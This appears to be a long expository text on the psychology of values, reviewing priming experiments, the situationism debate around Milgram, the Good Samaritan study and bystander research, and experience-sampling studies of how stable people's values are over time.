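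People who learned about both kinds of benefit didn't recycle significantly more than the controls, even though they had the environmental information too. Schwartz's circle may explain this, because saving money serves self-enhancement, which opposes the self-transcendence that motivates care for nature. Cardiff University's *Environmental behaviour* therefore suggests that a message about car-sharing may promote recycling only if all the reasons it gives are environmental. But each group had only about 12 people, so the difference between 83 and 50 percent could also be due to chance.

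### Pleasing the researcher and avoiding blame

People may follow a reminder for reasons that have little to do with their values. Someone who has just listed reasons for equality may divide points evenly because he thinks the researcher expects it. In the 2009 experiments on equality, Maio and colleagues presented the tasks as separate studies, and none of the 90 students in the first experiment reported afterward that they had suspected a connection. The swimmers didn't know anyone was timing them, and the Facebook users were scrolling through their own feeds. Compliance more plausibly explains the results of the headline experiments, where people only said what they would share, and of the oaths, which made the desired behavior obvious.

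An open request doesn't guarantee compliance either. Dickerson and colleagues describe an earlier study in which some people responded to prominent signs asking for shorter showers by sabotaging the signs and taking extremely long showers.

New information can't explain much of the water saving, because the flyer repeated advice already on the shower room wall. It is a better explanation for the car-sharing study, where participants may have learned something about pollution, but facts about cars would not have taught them how to dispose of paper.

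Social norms probably contributed to some of the accuracy results, because several prompts told people what others thought. But judging one neutral headline, which gave no information about other people's views, reduced willingness to share false news by 8 percent on its own. Fear of disapproval is harder to rule out in the shower room, which had no separate stalls. But if the women were mainly worried about looking like hypocrites, those who had put their names on a public flyer should have turned off the water more often than those who had only answered questions, and they didn't.

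### Can a reminder change the value itself?

Activation should fade when people start thinking about something else, whereas a change in a value's importance should last. Milton Rokeach, an American psychologist who studied values before Schwartz, developed a method called self-confrontation to produce such lasting changes. People receive feedback suggesting that their value priorities don't fit their view of themselves as moral or competent. This makes them dissatisfied with themselves, and they can relieve the dissatisfaction by changing those priorities.

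Maio and colleagues used this method in the 2009 experiment that supported the oppositions in Schwartz's circle. They asked 175 students to rank 16 values, then showed most of them an invented ranking, presented as the average for their university. One version put loyalty, equality, helpfulness and a world at peace in the top four places. The students compared this ranking with their own, read that their peers cared about the welfare of all human beings, and explained in writing why their peers held these values. They then ranked 16 other values.

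Students who saw this version ranked the new self-transcendence values, such as honesty and social justice, an average of 2.3 places higher than they had ranked the first set, and self-enhancement values, such as wealth and authority, 2.6 places lower. The control group hardly changed. In a ranking, some values have to fall if others rise, so the fall alone is not evidence for the circle. Openness and conservation values stayed roughly where they were, which is better evidence for it.

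The students ranked the second set in the same session, soon after learning what their peers supposedly admired. They may have wanted to fit in, or the feedback may have activated some values without changing how much the students cared about them in general. Maio and colleagues didn't measure behavior in this experiment or ask the students to rank their values again later.

A rating taken right after an experimental task can't show whether a value has become more important to someone or only seems so temporarily because it is active. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* makes this point in a review of 25 experiments that tried to change people's values. Most effects were small to medium, and publication bias may have inflated them. The review identifies only two studies that tested whether the changes lasted.

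In one of these, Arieli and colleagues gave students in Israel a 30-minute program to increase their concern for others. The students read evidence that people are kinder than most of us realize, recalled a time they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade others that benevolence is important. The immediate effect on the importance of self-transcendence values was d = 0.53, and in a separate experiment with 58 students it was 0.43 after four weeks. In the other study, by Hirose, people imagined how they would feel if they achieved each of their values. Their ratings rose at first, but three months later the increase remained only for protecting the environment, social justice and social order.

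Activation alone can't easily explain an effect that lasts four weeks, unless the program changed what the students noticed or did in the meantime. The program also combined reminders with persuasion and information about how other people behave, so we can't tell which part caused the effect. To find out, researchers could give one group only the reminder and another the full program, then compare the groups' ratings and behavior a month later.

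## Do situations overpower people's values?

A deadline, a silent bystander or an official giving orders might keep people from acting on their values. In several famous experiments, such features of the situation changed behavior a great deal, while measures of personality predicted little. These experiments led to situationism, the view that situations explain behavior better than broad character traits do.

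Someone who values helping may fail to help for three reasons. The value may be inactive, it may be active but outweighed by something else they care about, or they may not see that it applies, perhaps because they mistake an ill man for a sleeping drunk. Only the first reason conflicts with the idea that a person's values have fixed weights. Even with fixed weights, people may find helping too burdensome or not realize that anyone needs help.

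### Honest in one place, dishonest in another

The oldest situationist finding comes from the 1920s, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May studied how schoolchildren resisted temptations to deceive. *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) summarizes the results as showing that a person who was honest in one situation was not particularly likely to be honest in the next.

In 1968, the psychologist Walter Mischel reported a similar limit for personality questionnaires. Whatever the trait, scores usually correlated between 0.20 and 0.30 with what people did outside the questionnaire. Even at 0.30, someone who scores above the median on the questionnaire has only about a 60 percent chance of being above the median on the behavior.

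People can be honest in one situation and dishonest in another without the value of honesty switching on and off. A girl might copy answers in a spelling test but hand in money she finds. She may want good marks more than she wants money, so honesty could have mattered as much to her both times but been outweighed in the test. She may also think of copying as classmates helping each other, and so not see that honesty applies.

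### Seminarians on their way to a talk

John Darley and Daniel Batson based their experiment on the parable of the Good Samaritan. In it, a priest and a temple official pass a man whom robbers have left half dead, and a Samaritan, a religious outcast, stops to help. Darley and Batson imagined that the priest and the official had their minds on religion and were in a hurry, so they varied what their participants were thinking about and how hurried they were.

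Their participants were 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk, either on the parable or on jobs that suit seminary graduates, then walked to the building next door to record it. An assistant told some students they were late, others that the recording room was ready, and others that they had a few minutes to spare. In an alley on the way, a man sat slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, and coughed and groaned as the student went by.

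The man, who didn't know which instructions the student had received, scored the student's response from 0 to 5. Students scored 0 if they didn't notice that he might need help, 1 if they noticed but did nothing, 2 if they told someone else about him, and 3 if they stopped to ask whether he needed help. The highest scores went to students who took him inside or refused to leave him.

| Hurry | Students | Offered help | Average score, parable talk | Average score, jobs talk |
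|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 5 (63%) | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Intermediate | 22 | 10 (45%) | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| High | 10 | 1 (10%) | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Hurry had a significant effect, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. One of the ten late students helped. If two had, the difference between them and the students with time to spare would not have been significant on a standard test.

The topic of the talk is more relevant to activation, because preparing to speak about the Good Samaritan is in effect a value prime, much stronger than a few words in a puzzle. Ten of the 19 students assigned the parable offered help (53 percent), compared with six of the 21 assigned the other topic (29 percent), but the difference was not statistically significant. On several occasions, a student on his way to talk about the parable stepped over the man. Darley and Batson concluded that having norms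 about helping in mind matters less than they and many others would have expected.

### Did the parable really make no difference?

Anthony Greenwald, another social psychologist, disputed this conclusion in a 1975 reanalysis, arguing that the results favored an effect of the parable over no effect. The rate of helping was 24 percentage points higher in the parable group, but with so few students, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 points lower to 54 points higher. The experiment therefore can't distinguish no effect from a very large one. A study of this size would detect an effect of d = 0.37, the average in Dai's meta-analysis of priming, only about one time in five.

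A rough calculation also supports Greenwald. The observed counts are about 3.4 times as probable with true helping rates of 53 and 29 percent as with a rate of 40 percent in both groups. But this comparison favors an effect of the parable as much as possible, because it takes the rates from the data. It is a reason to doubt that the parable had no effect, but only weak evidence that it had one.

In the table, the parable seems to have made the most difference to students who had time to spare. That would make sense if the parable activated concern for strangers, but the need to be on time outweighed it in hurried students. However, the low-hurry group had only five students with the parable and three with the other topic, and the parable's effect did not vary significantly with hurry.

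### What did the hurried students see?

In interviews afterward, almost all the hurried students mentioned the man as possibly in need of help, but many seemed not to have realized this while they were in the alley. According to Darley and Batson, some had not perceived the scene "as an occasion for an ethical decision." The scores support this. The ten hurried students had a total score of 7, and the one who helped must have scored at least 2. The nine who didn't help therefore had at most 5 points between them, so at least four of them scored 0, meaning they failed to notice that the man might need help.

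Other students arrived anxious and upset, and had apparently decided not to stop. They were hurrying because the experimenter was depending on them, so they had to let down either him or the man in the doorway. Darley and Batson describe this as conflict rather than callousness. These students may have weighted their values the same as ever, but stopping required a greater sacrifice, as it did for the man in the earlier example who would lose his appointment if he stopped to pick up groceries.

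It is hard to believe that the value of helping was inactive in students who were rehearsing a talk about it. More likely, something else outweighed it or they didn't see that it applied. A student could be thinking hard about what Jesus meant by a neighbor and not connect this with the man at his feet. The experiments with left-handed job candidates also suggested that people can miss such connections. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having the man ask aloud for help. A student who still hurried past would presumably have seen that the man needed help, so something else must have outweighed it.

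The students had also filled in questionnaires about their religiosity, and none of the measures predicted who would help. This is weak evidence against the influence of values, because the questionnaires measured why and how people were religious, not how much they cared about strangers. Future ministers may also differ too little in how much they care about strangers for any measure to predict much.

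Religiosity did predict how the 16 helpers behaved. Those who saw religion as a continuing search for meaning tended to accept the man's assurance that he was all right, while those with orthodox beliefs were more likely to insist on a plan of their own, such as taking him for coffee. Darley and Batson suggest that people decide instantly whether to stop but take longer to decide how to help, which gives personality more influence over the second decision. They proposed this after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested separately.

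### A coin in a phone booth

In 1972, Alice Isen and Paula Levin reported an even more striking result from a much smaller change. They left a dime in the coin return of a public telephone for some callers and not for others. As each caller left the booth, a woman dropped a folder of papers in their path. According to *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris, 1998), 14 of the 16 people who found a dime helped her, compared with one of the 25 who didn't find one.

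This would be better evidence for activation than the seminary experiment. Finding a dime doesn't make it any harder or easier to pick up papers, so difficulty can't explain the result. It's also unlikely to change what people think helping is good for. Perhaps finding money puts people in a good mood, which brings kindness to mind or makes them look around more.

The result that people who find a dime are more likely to help is also the least reliable of the famous ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) mentions problems in replicating it, but adds that many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. The effect is suspiciously large. The counts imply a correlation of 0.85 between finding a dime and helping, while benevolence had a correlation of only 0.38 with cooperation in Schwartz's money-sharing experiment.

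### Why did Milgram's participants obey?

Stanley Milgram's participants thought they were in a study of memory and had to punish another volunteer's mistakes with increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, and the other volunteer, who sat in the next room, was an accomplice. In the best-known version, the accomplice was screaming and demanding to be let out by 270 volts, while an experimenter told the participant to continue. Eighty percent of participants went at least that far, and 65 percent continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

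People expect far less obedience than this. Doris describes a survey in which Milgram asked people how they would behave in the experiment. On average, they thought they would stop at about 150 volts, and none expected to go past 300. They predicted that at most 1 or 2 percent of others would reach 450. This may be because a description of the experiment makes the victim's suffering vivid but leaves out how awkward it is to defy someone face to face.

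The 65 percent figure comes from one of many versions. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, count 24 experimental conditions, and about two thirds of participants obeyed in only some of them. In one version, two experimenters gave contradictory orders when the shocks reached 150 volts, and participants stopped at that level or one step later. They had evidently still been concerned for the learner, and that concern determined what they did once the experimenters were no longer united against it.

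Participants' behavior during the experiment also suggests that their concern for others was active. Many hesitated, and the experimenter had to press them to continue, sometimes with arguments that weren't in his script. In more recent virtual reality experiments, people who gave shocks showed considerable stress. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* describes participants who tried to help the learner by saying the correct answers louder, which they would have had no reason to do if their concern for others had been inactive.

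So the most natural reading is that participants cared about the learner, but something else outweighed this concern. Researchers disagree about what it was. Milgram thought that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out another person's wishes and don't feel fully responsible. Reicher, Haslam and Smith, in *Working Toward the Experimenter*, propose instead that participants identified with the experimenter and worked toward his goals. On this "engaged followership" account, people gave shocks partly because they valued science and thought they were contributing to it.

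Participants' distress doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Grzyb and Dolinski cite it as evidence against engaged followership, because willing followers shouldn't need so much pressure. But *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, 2022), which defends that account, cites evidence that participants remained sensitive to the learner's plight while they continued. A person can believe in a project and still hate what it requires. Distress is harder to reconcile with a strong version of the agentic state, in which people no longer care what happens to the victim, but Milgram himself acknowledged that his participants were under acute stress.

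Evidence is mixed on whether people in obedience experiments obey because they value science. FORRT reports a 2014 meta-analysis of Milgram's conditions in which obedience depended most on how legitimate the scientific enterprise seemed. But Grzyb and Dolinski describe a 2025 experiment in which people obeyed just as much when they thought they were taking part in a commercial marketing test. If participants had obeyed mainly for science, obedience should have fallen.

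Fear of confrontation may help explain why many of Milgram's participants obeyed. In a recent comparison of his conditions, an average of 55 percent of participants gave every shock when stopping meant openly defying the experimenter, and 11 percent did when it didn't. The conditions also differed in other ways, so confrontation may not explain the whole gap. If it explains much of it, then part of what outweighed participants' concern for the learner was a wish not to be rude, which is close to the value Schwartz calls conformity.

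Some participants may not have seen that concern for the learner required them to stop. In interviews after the experiment, many said they had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm. Haslam and Reicher, in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, interpret these interviews as support for engaged followership, although relatively few participants mentioned a commitment to the experimenter's goals. We should be cautious about either interpretation, because people who have just given what they thought were painful shocks have good reason to look for excuses. Their distress also suggests that they were not quite sure the shocks were harmless.

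Grzyb and Dolinski also ran a new experiment with 80 people in Poland. They observed that Milgram's "teacher" only tests the learner and punishes mistakes. Half of their participants first taught the learner the material, which the researchers thought would make them feel more responsible for him. Of the 40 people who only tested the learner, 36 (90 percent) continued to 150 volts, the maximum in this experiment, as did 31 of the 40 who had taught him (77.5 percent). This difference was not significant, but the experimenter had to prompt those who had taught the learner significantly more often. High obedience up to 150 volts is therefore not limited to the 1960s. The additional prompting suggests that teaching the learner made him harder to ignore, but this usually didn't change what people did.

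### Silent bystanders and street cameras

In a 1969 experiment by Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin, participants heard a crash in the next room, followed by a woman's screams and cries of pain. Seventy percent of those who were alone tried to help, compared with 7 percent of those sitting with a stranger who didn't react.

The stranger's calm may have suggested that nothing was seriously wrong, in which case participants didn't see that the value of helping applied. John Sabini and Maury Silver, two psychologists who criticized the situationists, gave more weight to embarrassment. A man who rushes in to rescue someone who is fine will look foolish, and he may not realize how strongly he is affected by his fear of that. On their account, the value was active but outweighed. Under either explanation, people may care about the woman as much when they have company as when they are alone.

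Evidence from real emergencies looks more encouraging. *Would I be helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) used security camera footage to study how often anyone intervenes in public conflicts. At least one bystander intervened in 91 percent of 219 recordings from Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and on average about four people did, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

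These numbers are the victim's chances of getting help, which can be high even if each bystander is unlikely to act. The average recording had about 16 bystanders. If each had only a 14 percent chance of stepping in, independently of the others, someone would step in 91 percent of the time. In the recordings, about 23 percent of bystanders intervened. Most did nothing, but the recordings don't show whether they didn't care, were afraid, or saw that others were already helping.

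PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* also reports some limitations. The researchers counted even a calming touch as intervening, and filmed in areas with many bars and nightclubs, where some bystanders had probably been drinking. Still, the recordings show that the 7 percent in Latané and Rodin's experiment is a poor guide to whether a crowd will leave someone without help.

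### From the experiments to the absence of character

Two philosophers, Gilbert Harman in 1999 and John Doris in his 1998 paper and his 2002 book *Lack of Character*, used these experiments to argue that most people lack the traits that we ordinarily attribute to them. Their target was virtue ethics in the tradition of Aristotle, which treats good character as central to living well. The argument concerns what Doris calls global traits. Someone with a global trait of compassion acts compassionately both when the same kind of situation recurs and across very different situations that call for compassion. In outline, the argument runs:

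1. If most people had global virtues or vices, well-designed experiments would find most people behaving in the way those traits lead us to expect.
2. Experiments don't find this. Whether people help often depends on small things that shouldn't matter to a compassionate person, such as a dime.
3. Therefore, most people don't have global virtues or vices.
4. Aristotelian virtue ethics assumes that people do have such traits, and uses them to explain behavior.
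5. Therefore, Aristotelian virtue ethics rests on a mistaken psychology.

The argument allows that people can be kind, as most of those who found a dime were, and that people differ. Doris accepts that people have local traits, which are dispositions tied to narrow situations. For example, a person might reliably help with dropped papers after finding a dime and reliably not help otherwise. Harman wrote in 1999 that there may be no such thing as character, but by 2009 he no longer thought that social psychology demonstrates this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*.

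Even if the argument succeeds, it is about traits, and a person can have a value without the matching trait. Doris relies on this distinction in one of his examples. A colleague with whom you have long flirted invites you to dinner while your spouse is away. Doris advises you to decline because, though you sincerely value fidelity, you can't be sure of acting on that value after some wine. People who know that situations affect them can use their values to choose which situations to enter.

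Apart from Hartshorne and May's work, the experiments cited for the second premise observed each person in only one situation, so they can't show directly that anyone was inconsistent. Suppose the seminary results reflect three kinds of students. The most compassionate 10 percent stop even when they are late, another 53 percent stop only when they have time, and the other 37 percent never stop. This fits the helping rates in the most and least hurried groups, even though the students' order of compassion never changes. Doris could rightly reply that the middle group still lacks compassion in his demanding sense, but the experiments would then be compatible with large and stable differences in how much people care.

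### Are situations really stronger than traits?

One reply came in 1983, when David Funder and Daniel Ozer pointed out that situationists described their own results as percentages or differences between groups, but described personality research in correlations, which look small. Funder and Ozer converted some of the best-known situational effects into correlations and found them about as large as the effects of traits (critics had by then raised the supposed ceiling on trait effects to 0.40). In the seminary experiment, being in a hurry correlated at −0.37 with offering help, a relation almost exactly as strong as the one between benevolence and cooperation in Schwartz's experiment.

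This undermines the claim that situations matter more than people do. We can't assume that whatever a personality questionnaire fails to explain is due to the situation, because any one feature of the situation leaves just as much unexplained. The comparison is rough, however, since a researcher can get a larger effect by creating a more extreme situation. If Latané and Rodin's two groups were the same size, the silent stranger's effect would correspond to a correlation of about 0.65. The reply also doesn't answer Doris's point that some of the influences are morally trivial. A correlation of 0.40 between a trait and behavior leaves much of the variation in behavior unexplained, so something as trivial as finding a dime could still affect what people do.

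In *Errors about errors*, Gopal Sreenivasan (2002) accepts the data but argues that the experiments aren't a fair test of traits, because the researchers classified situations by their own view of them, which the participants may not have shared. If a student doesn't see that a man is in need, we learn little from his walking on about how he treats people he knows to be in need. This objection works well for the four or more hurried students who scored 0, but badly for Milgram's participants, who could hear the learner screaming.

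Doris anticipated part of this reply. Some philosophers think that virtue is mainly a reliable ability to see what matters in a situation, so a virtuous person might see correctly and still occasionally fail to act. Doris answers that hurry seems to have made the seminarians worse at seeing what mattered, which means their moral perception wasn't reliable either. So "he didn't see that it applied" doesn't always excuse someone for not acting on a value, since people who care a great deal about something may learn to look for it.

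Rachana Kamtekar argues that Harman and Doris misunderstand character. In the Aristotelian tradition, virtue requires judgment as well as habit, and a person with good judgment won't behave the same way everywhere. Her conduct may look inconsistent to an observer but make sense given her goals. A seminarian who has promised to be somewhere might reasonably decide that a man with a cough can wait. This argument doesn't explain the phone booth results, however, because nobody would give the lack of a dime as a reason for not helping. It also doesn't apply to seminarians who never noticed there was a decision to make.

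Other defenders of Aristotle reply that he never expected virtue to be common, so it is no surprise that most people fail these tests. Doris concedes that the experiments can't rule out a few truly virtuous people. But he thinks that if virtue is so rare, virtue ethics loses much of its appeal, which lies in describing a character that ordinary people could hope to develop.

Christian Miller agrees with the situationists that most people lack the traditional virtues, but doesn't conclude that they have only local traits. Miller (2023) argues that psychological research shows that character is more complicated than the usual categories of virtue and vice allow, and that most people have what he calls mixed character. A mixed trait operates across many situations but includes both good and bad dispositions. Someone might be generally inclined to relieve suffering, but also to avoid embarrassment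 and to obey people who seem to be in charge. This person would help the woman behind the wall when alone but sit still beside a silent stranger, while caring about the same things in both situations.

Miller's view fits Milgram's participants better than the idea that situations simply overpower values, because it explains why they were upset while they obeyed. It also predicts more consistency than Doris's theory of local traits does. If the fear of embarrassment is a general disposition, someone who keeps quiet beside an unresponsive stranger should also find it unusually hard to defy an experimenter. Local traits alone would give no reason to expect this. To test the prediction, researchers would have to follow the same people across situations.

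## How stable are a person's values from moment to moment and year to year?

Researchers use experience sampling to follow the same people across situations. They prompt participants at random moments in daily life, usually on their phones, and ask what they are doing and what is going on in their minds. With dozens of answers from each person, researchers can compare a student in a lecture on Tuesday with the same student watching television on Friday.

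Researchers can measure value states, such as how much safety matters to someone while cycling home in the dark, as well as the value traits that ordinary questionnaires measure.

### A week of ordinary activities

Skimina and colleagues recruited 374 people in Poland, mostly women, with an average age of 24. For a week, an app prompted them seven times a day to write down what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and say whether they had chosen to do it. They then rated, from 1 to 4, how important nine goals had been to them during the activity. Each goal stood for one value. For example, "avoid danger" stood for personal security, and helping people they cared about stood for benevolence.

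The participants answered about three quarters of the prompts and reported 13,873 activities. They may have missed more prompts while driving or looking after someone, so the data may underrepresent moments when safety or benevolence mattered most.

To find out which values went with which activities, the researchers looked at the activities people had chosen. They corrected for some people's habit of giving high ratings, then identified the activities for which a value's rating was unusually high. The table shows how often each value stood out.

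| Activity | Most frequent value | Share | Next most frequent value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching television (except news) | Hedonism | 49% | Stimulation | 16% |
| Traveling by car, bus, train or plane | Personal security | 44% | Universalism | 14% |
| Preparing for school | Achievement | 43% | Universalism | 14% |
| Cleaning the house, washing clothes | Benevolence | 36% | Conformity | 19% |
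| Working | Universalism | 36% | Conformity | 21% |
| Sleeping | Power | 49% | Hedonism | 18% |

Most of these results make sense, but the link between sleep and power is odd. The item for power asked how important it was to "gain some advantage for yourself", and participants probably took this to include a good night's rest. The link between work and universalism is also odd. The item for universalism asked about helping someone they didn't know, which Skimina and colleagues think participants partly understood as doing what was expected of them. Some may simply have had jobs in which they helped strangers, as a cashier or a nurse does.

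Even a well-worded item measures more than a value's weight. A woman who gives safety the same weight all day would probably still say that avoiding danger mattered more on the motorway than on her sofa, because the sofa poses no danger. Her rating would depend on both the weight and, in the three models' notation, vᵢ(x), which is how much an activity helps or harms the value. So value states can vary a great deal even if weights are fixed.

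The same problem affects a comparison between value states and value traits. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, used the same 13,873 activities and found that people's value states and value traits differed substantially in their order of importance. They suggest that the importance of a value state depends more on the situation than on the person's general priorities. They may be right, but a student who cares deeply about strangers may also have few chances to help one in a week of lectures and housework. Universalism would then rank low among her value states, even if she gave it full weight whenever a stranger needed her.

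The value states formed Schwartz's circle when people had chosen the activity, but not when other people or circumstances had imposed it. We would expect this if people choose activities that serve compatible values, while imposed activities may serve any mixture of values. But people may also watch television out of habit and, when the phone buzzes, report the goals that watching television usually serves.

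### Differences between people and changes within one person

A pattern that holds between people need not hold within any one of them. In *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure*, Skimina (2020) notes that people who value tradition more tend to engage in religious practices more often, but people who value caring for their loved ones more do not. Yet people do value caring for loved ones more at the moments when they are engaged in religious practice. Skimina suggests that tradition may bring someone to church, where praying for her family brings caring for them to mind. A questionnaire can't detect this because it measures only how much she cares about her family in general.

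In *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021) examined which values go together across different people and which go together within one person over time. They did this separately for value traits and value states, then compared the four resulting structures. They collected data in three rounds, five to seven weeks apart, with 449, 293 and 218 adults. In each round, participants completed a values questionnaire and a week of experience sampling.

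All four maps were stable over time and fitted Schwartz's circle to some degree. The researchers argue that the map of states within a person is the most accurate test of the circle, because the theory is about conflicts that a person faces when acting. An ambitious and energetic student may both study more and help her friends more than most students do, so achievement and benevolence could be positively correlated across people. But in any given hour, she may have to choose between studying and helping a friend.

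The relations among a person's values can stay the same while the importance of those values changes. If a man cares more about achievement and power on Monday than on Sunday, and less about benevolence, the importance of all three has changed, but the relations among them still fit the circle.

Skimina also reports that value states vary more within people than between them. Studies of personality states, which are momentary expressions of traits such as being talkative or anxious, give an idea of how large the difference can be. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) cites intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.33 for states of the Big Five traits. The intraclass correlation is the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between people, so 67 to 82 percent of the variation was within people. Extraversion changes most from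 moment to moment, while agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness, is comparatively stable.

Some of this variation is measurement error. If someone could rate the same moment twice without remembering the first rating, the two ratings would not always match. In an intraclass correlation, that mismatch counts as change within the person, so the true share of change is somewhat smaller than these percentages.

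### How unstable moments produce stable averages

An intraclass correlation of 0.25 also means that if we pick two moments at random from each person's week, the two sets of ratings will correlate at about 0.25. So how much someone cared about helping at noon on Monday is a poor predictor of how much he will care at six on Thursday. But his average over many moments can still be very predictable.

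Suppose lasting differences between people contribute 1 unit of variance to each rating, and everything that changes from moment to moment contributes 3. Two ratings from the same person share only the lasting part, so they correlate at 1/4, or 0.25. If we average 50 ratings, the lasting part still contributes 1 unit, but the changing parts largely cancel out and contribute only 3/50, or 0.06. The average of 50 ratings should therefore correlate with the average of another 50 at 1/1.06, or about 0.94.

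The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k moments as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the correlation between single moments. When r is 0.25, the reliability is 0.63 for 5 moments, 0.77 for 10 and 0.89 for 25.

This helps explain why personality psychologists found stable traits while situationists found little consistency from one act to the next. A seminarian's behavior in one alley is a single moment, and even a perfect measure of his long-run average would correlate with it at only 0.5, the square root of 0.25.

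The formula holds only if the changes are independent from one moment to the next, and within a single week they may not be. A student might care more about achievement throughout the week of her exams. Suppose 1 of the 3 changing units lasts all week and the other 2 change from moment to moment. Averaging 50 ratings from that week reduces the momentary part to 0.04 but leaves the weekly part at 1. The averages of two different weeks would then correlate at 1/2.04, or only 0.49. Sampling a few moments in each of many weeks is therefore a better way to measure how much someone usually cares about a value than sampling many moments in one week.

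People's average personality states seem to be very stable. Fleeson, in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated Trait as Density Distributions*, reports three experience-sampling studies that each followed people for two to three weeks. The typical person regularly behaved at nearly every level of every trait, sometimes quiet and sometimes outgoing, yet differences between people's averages were almost perfectly stable. Fleeson therefore describes a trait as a distribution of states. Two people may both be reserved at a funeral and lively at a party, but one of them is lively for more of the week.

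All three models of choice can produce behavior that varies widely around a stable average, as long as a person's weeks resemble each other. Even if people always gave their values the same weights, their behavior would change from moment to moment as their options changed.

Fleeson also found that people differed consistently in how much they varied, and that for extraversion these differences partly reflected how strongly people reacted to relevant features of the situation. If values work the same way, the simplest activation model, in which a cue activates a value equally in everyone, is wrong.

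### If-then patterns

Mischel, whose criticism of personality questionnaires helped start the dispute over character, later argued that people are consistent in a way that doesn't show up in averages. With Yuichi Shoda, he proposed that each person has stable if-then patterns. For example, one man might become sarcastic when his boss criticizes him but stay calm when his wife does, while another does the reverse. They may be equally sarcastic on average, but someone who knows them well can tell them apart.

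They tested this with Jack Wright at a summer camp for children with behavior problems. Over several weeks, observers recorded how each child responded to recurring situations, such as being teased by another child or warned by an adult. The researchers compared each child with the others in the same situation, then checked whether the child's pattern across situations was similar on different occasions. It tended to be similar for behaviors such as verbal aggression. A child who was unusually aggressive when other children teased him, but not when adults warned him, was likely to show the same pattern again.

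In the resulting theory, as Bauditz and colleagues describe it, personality is a network of thoughts and feelings that turns situations into behavior. The network can stay the same while the behavior changes. Similarly, the weight a person gives a value can vary by context without being erratic. A woman might always give honesty a high weight with her friends and a low one when she negotiates a price, so anyone who knew both weights could predict her behavior well.

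Fixed weights can produce if-then patterns, so these patterns do not by themselves show that a person's weights change with context. Suppose Tom gives his standing among other children a weight of 0.8 and his independence from adults 0.2, while Sam gives standing 0.2 and independence 0.8. Teasing threatens only standing, and a warning from an adult threatens only independence. If the urge to lash out equals the weight of whatever is threatened, Tom's urge is 0.8 when he is teased and 0.2 when he is warned, and Sam's is 0.2 when he is teased and 0.8 when he is warned. Tom therefore has the stronger urge when the boys are teased and Sam has the stronger urge when they are warned, although neither boy's weights change.

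Activation can also explain the camp data, if teasing brings social standing to mind more readily for Tom than for Sam. An if-then pattern would be evidence for context weights only if it concerned a single value and the options served that value equally well in both situations. The camp study measured aggression, which could serve many different goals.

### Interpreting situations and choosing them

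Two people in the same place may see their situation differently. Bauditz and colleagues give the example of a traffic jam in which one commuter feels trapped and another enjoys the music. They call the interpretation construal and the objective situation contact. Researchers can't separate the two in most experience-sampling studies. A woman who reports feeling anxious and being in a threatening situation may have met a real threat or seen one where others wouldn't.

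To separate the effect of a situation from the effect of how people see it, Bauditz and colleagues first studied 189 people in six weekly online group discussions, which followed a standard format to keep the situations as similar as possible. The discussions began with friendly topics and later moved to controversial ones. In a second study, 1,596 people reported on their daily lives, including where they were, whom they were with and what they were doing. In both studies, people's personality states changed along with how they saw the situation, and the relations were small to medium. Because these relations appeared even when situations were nearly alike, the researchers conclude that how people see a situation is a primary driver of them. In daily life, however, some relations grew, shrank or reversed depending on the company, place or activity.

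A weakness of the evidence for construal is that the same person reported both the state and the situation. A bad mood might make someone feel less sociable and see the discussion as more hostile. Bauditz and colleagues mention earlier work in which several such relations weakened or disappeared once researchers accounted for mood.

These studies were about personality, but how people interpret a situation would matter for values as well. If one student sees a difficult seminar as a chance to excel and another sees it as a chance to be humiliated, they may behave differently even if they value achievement equally.

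People also choose many of their situations. Someone who values excitement may go climbing every Saturday, and her average state of stimulation will be high partly because of this. The habit would help keep her average stable, because the same value would lead her to climb each week.

There is little direct evidence that values shape everyday situations in this way. Kesberg and Keller (2018), in *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life*, asked 238 people in the United States and Germany to reconstruct a day's events and describe each situation. People who valued power reported more situations involving deception, and people who valued universalism or benevolence reported fewer. Those who valued tradition reported more conflict and criticism, and those who valued self-direction reported less.

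Kesberg and Keller found no clear overall pattern, though. They measured ten values and eight features of situations, so about four of the 80 possible relations would be significant by chance at the usual threshold. Their method also can't separate how people select situations from how they construe them. People who value power may seek out competitive settings where others deceive them, or they may just be more suspicious.

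### From year to year

To study longer periods, researchers mostly use questionnaires, which measure value traits. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* uses 34,129 sets of answers that 10,860 people gave over 11 years. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.45 for hedonism to 0.59 for conformity, so roughly half the variation was between people and half within them.

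Noise again accounts for some of this apparent change. If, for example, noise makes up 30 percent of the variation in a questionnaire score and lasting differences between people make up 50 percent, only 20 percent is left for real change. Even without this correction, the intraclass correlations are well above those for personality states, as we would expect if people answer a question about life in general by averaging over many moments.

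Values also seem to become more stable during early adulthood. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* follows a German panel whose members were, on average, 21 in 1990. In the early waves, the correlation between one wave and the next was typically about 0.50. Between the last two waves, it was 0.65 for openness to change, 0.72 for conservation and 0.64 for self-enhancement. The later waves included over three times as many people as the first, so some of the increase may come from the change in participants. Noise in the questionnaires lowers all these correlations.

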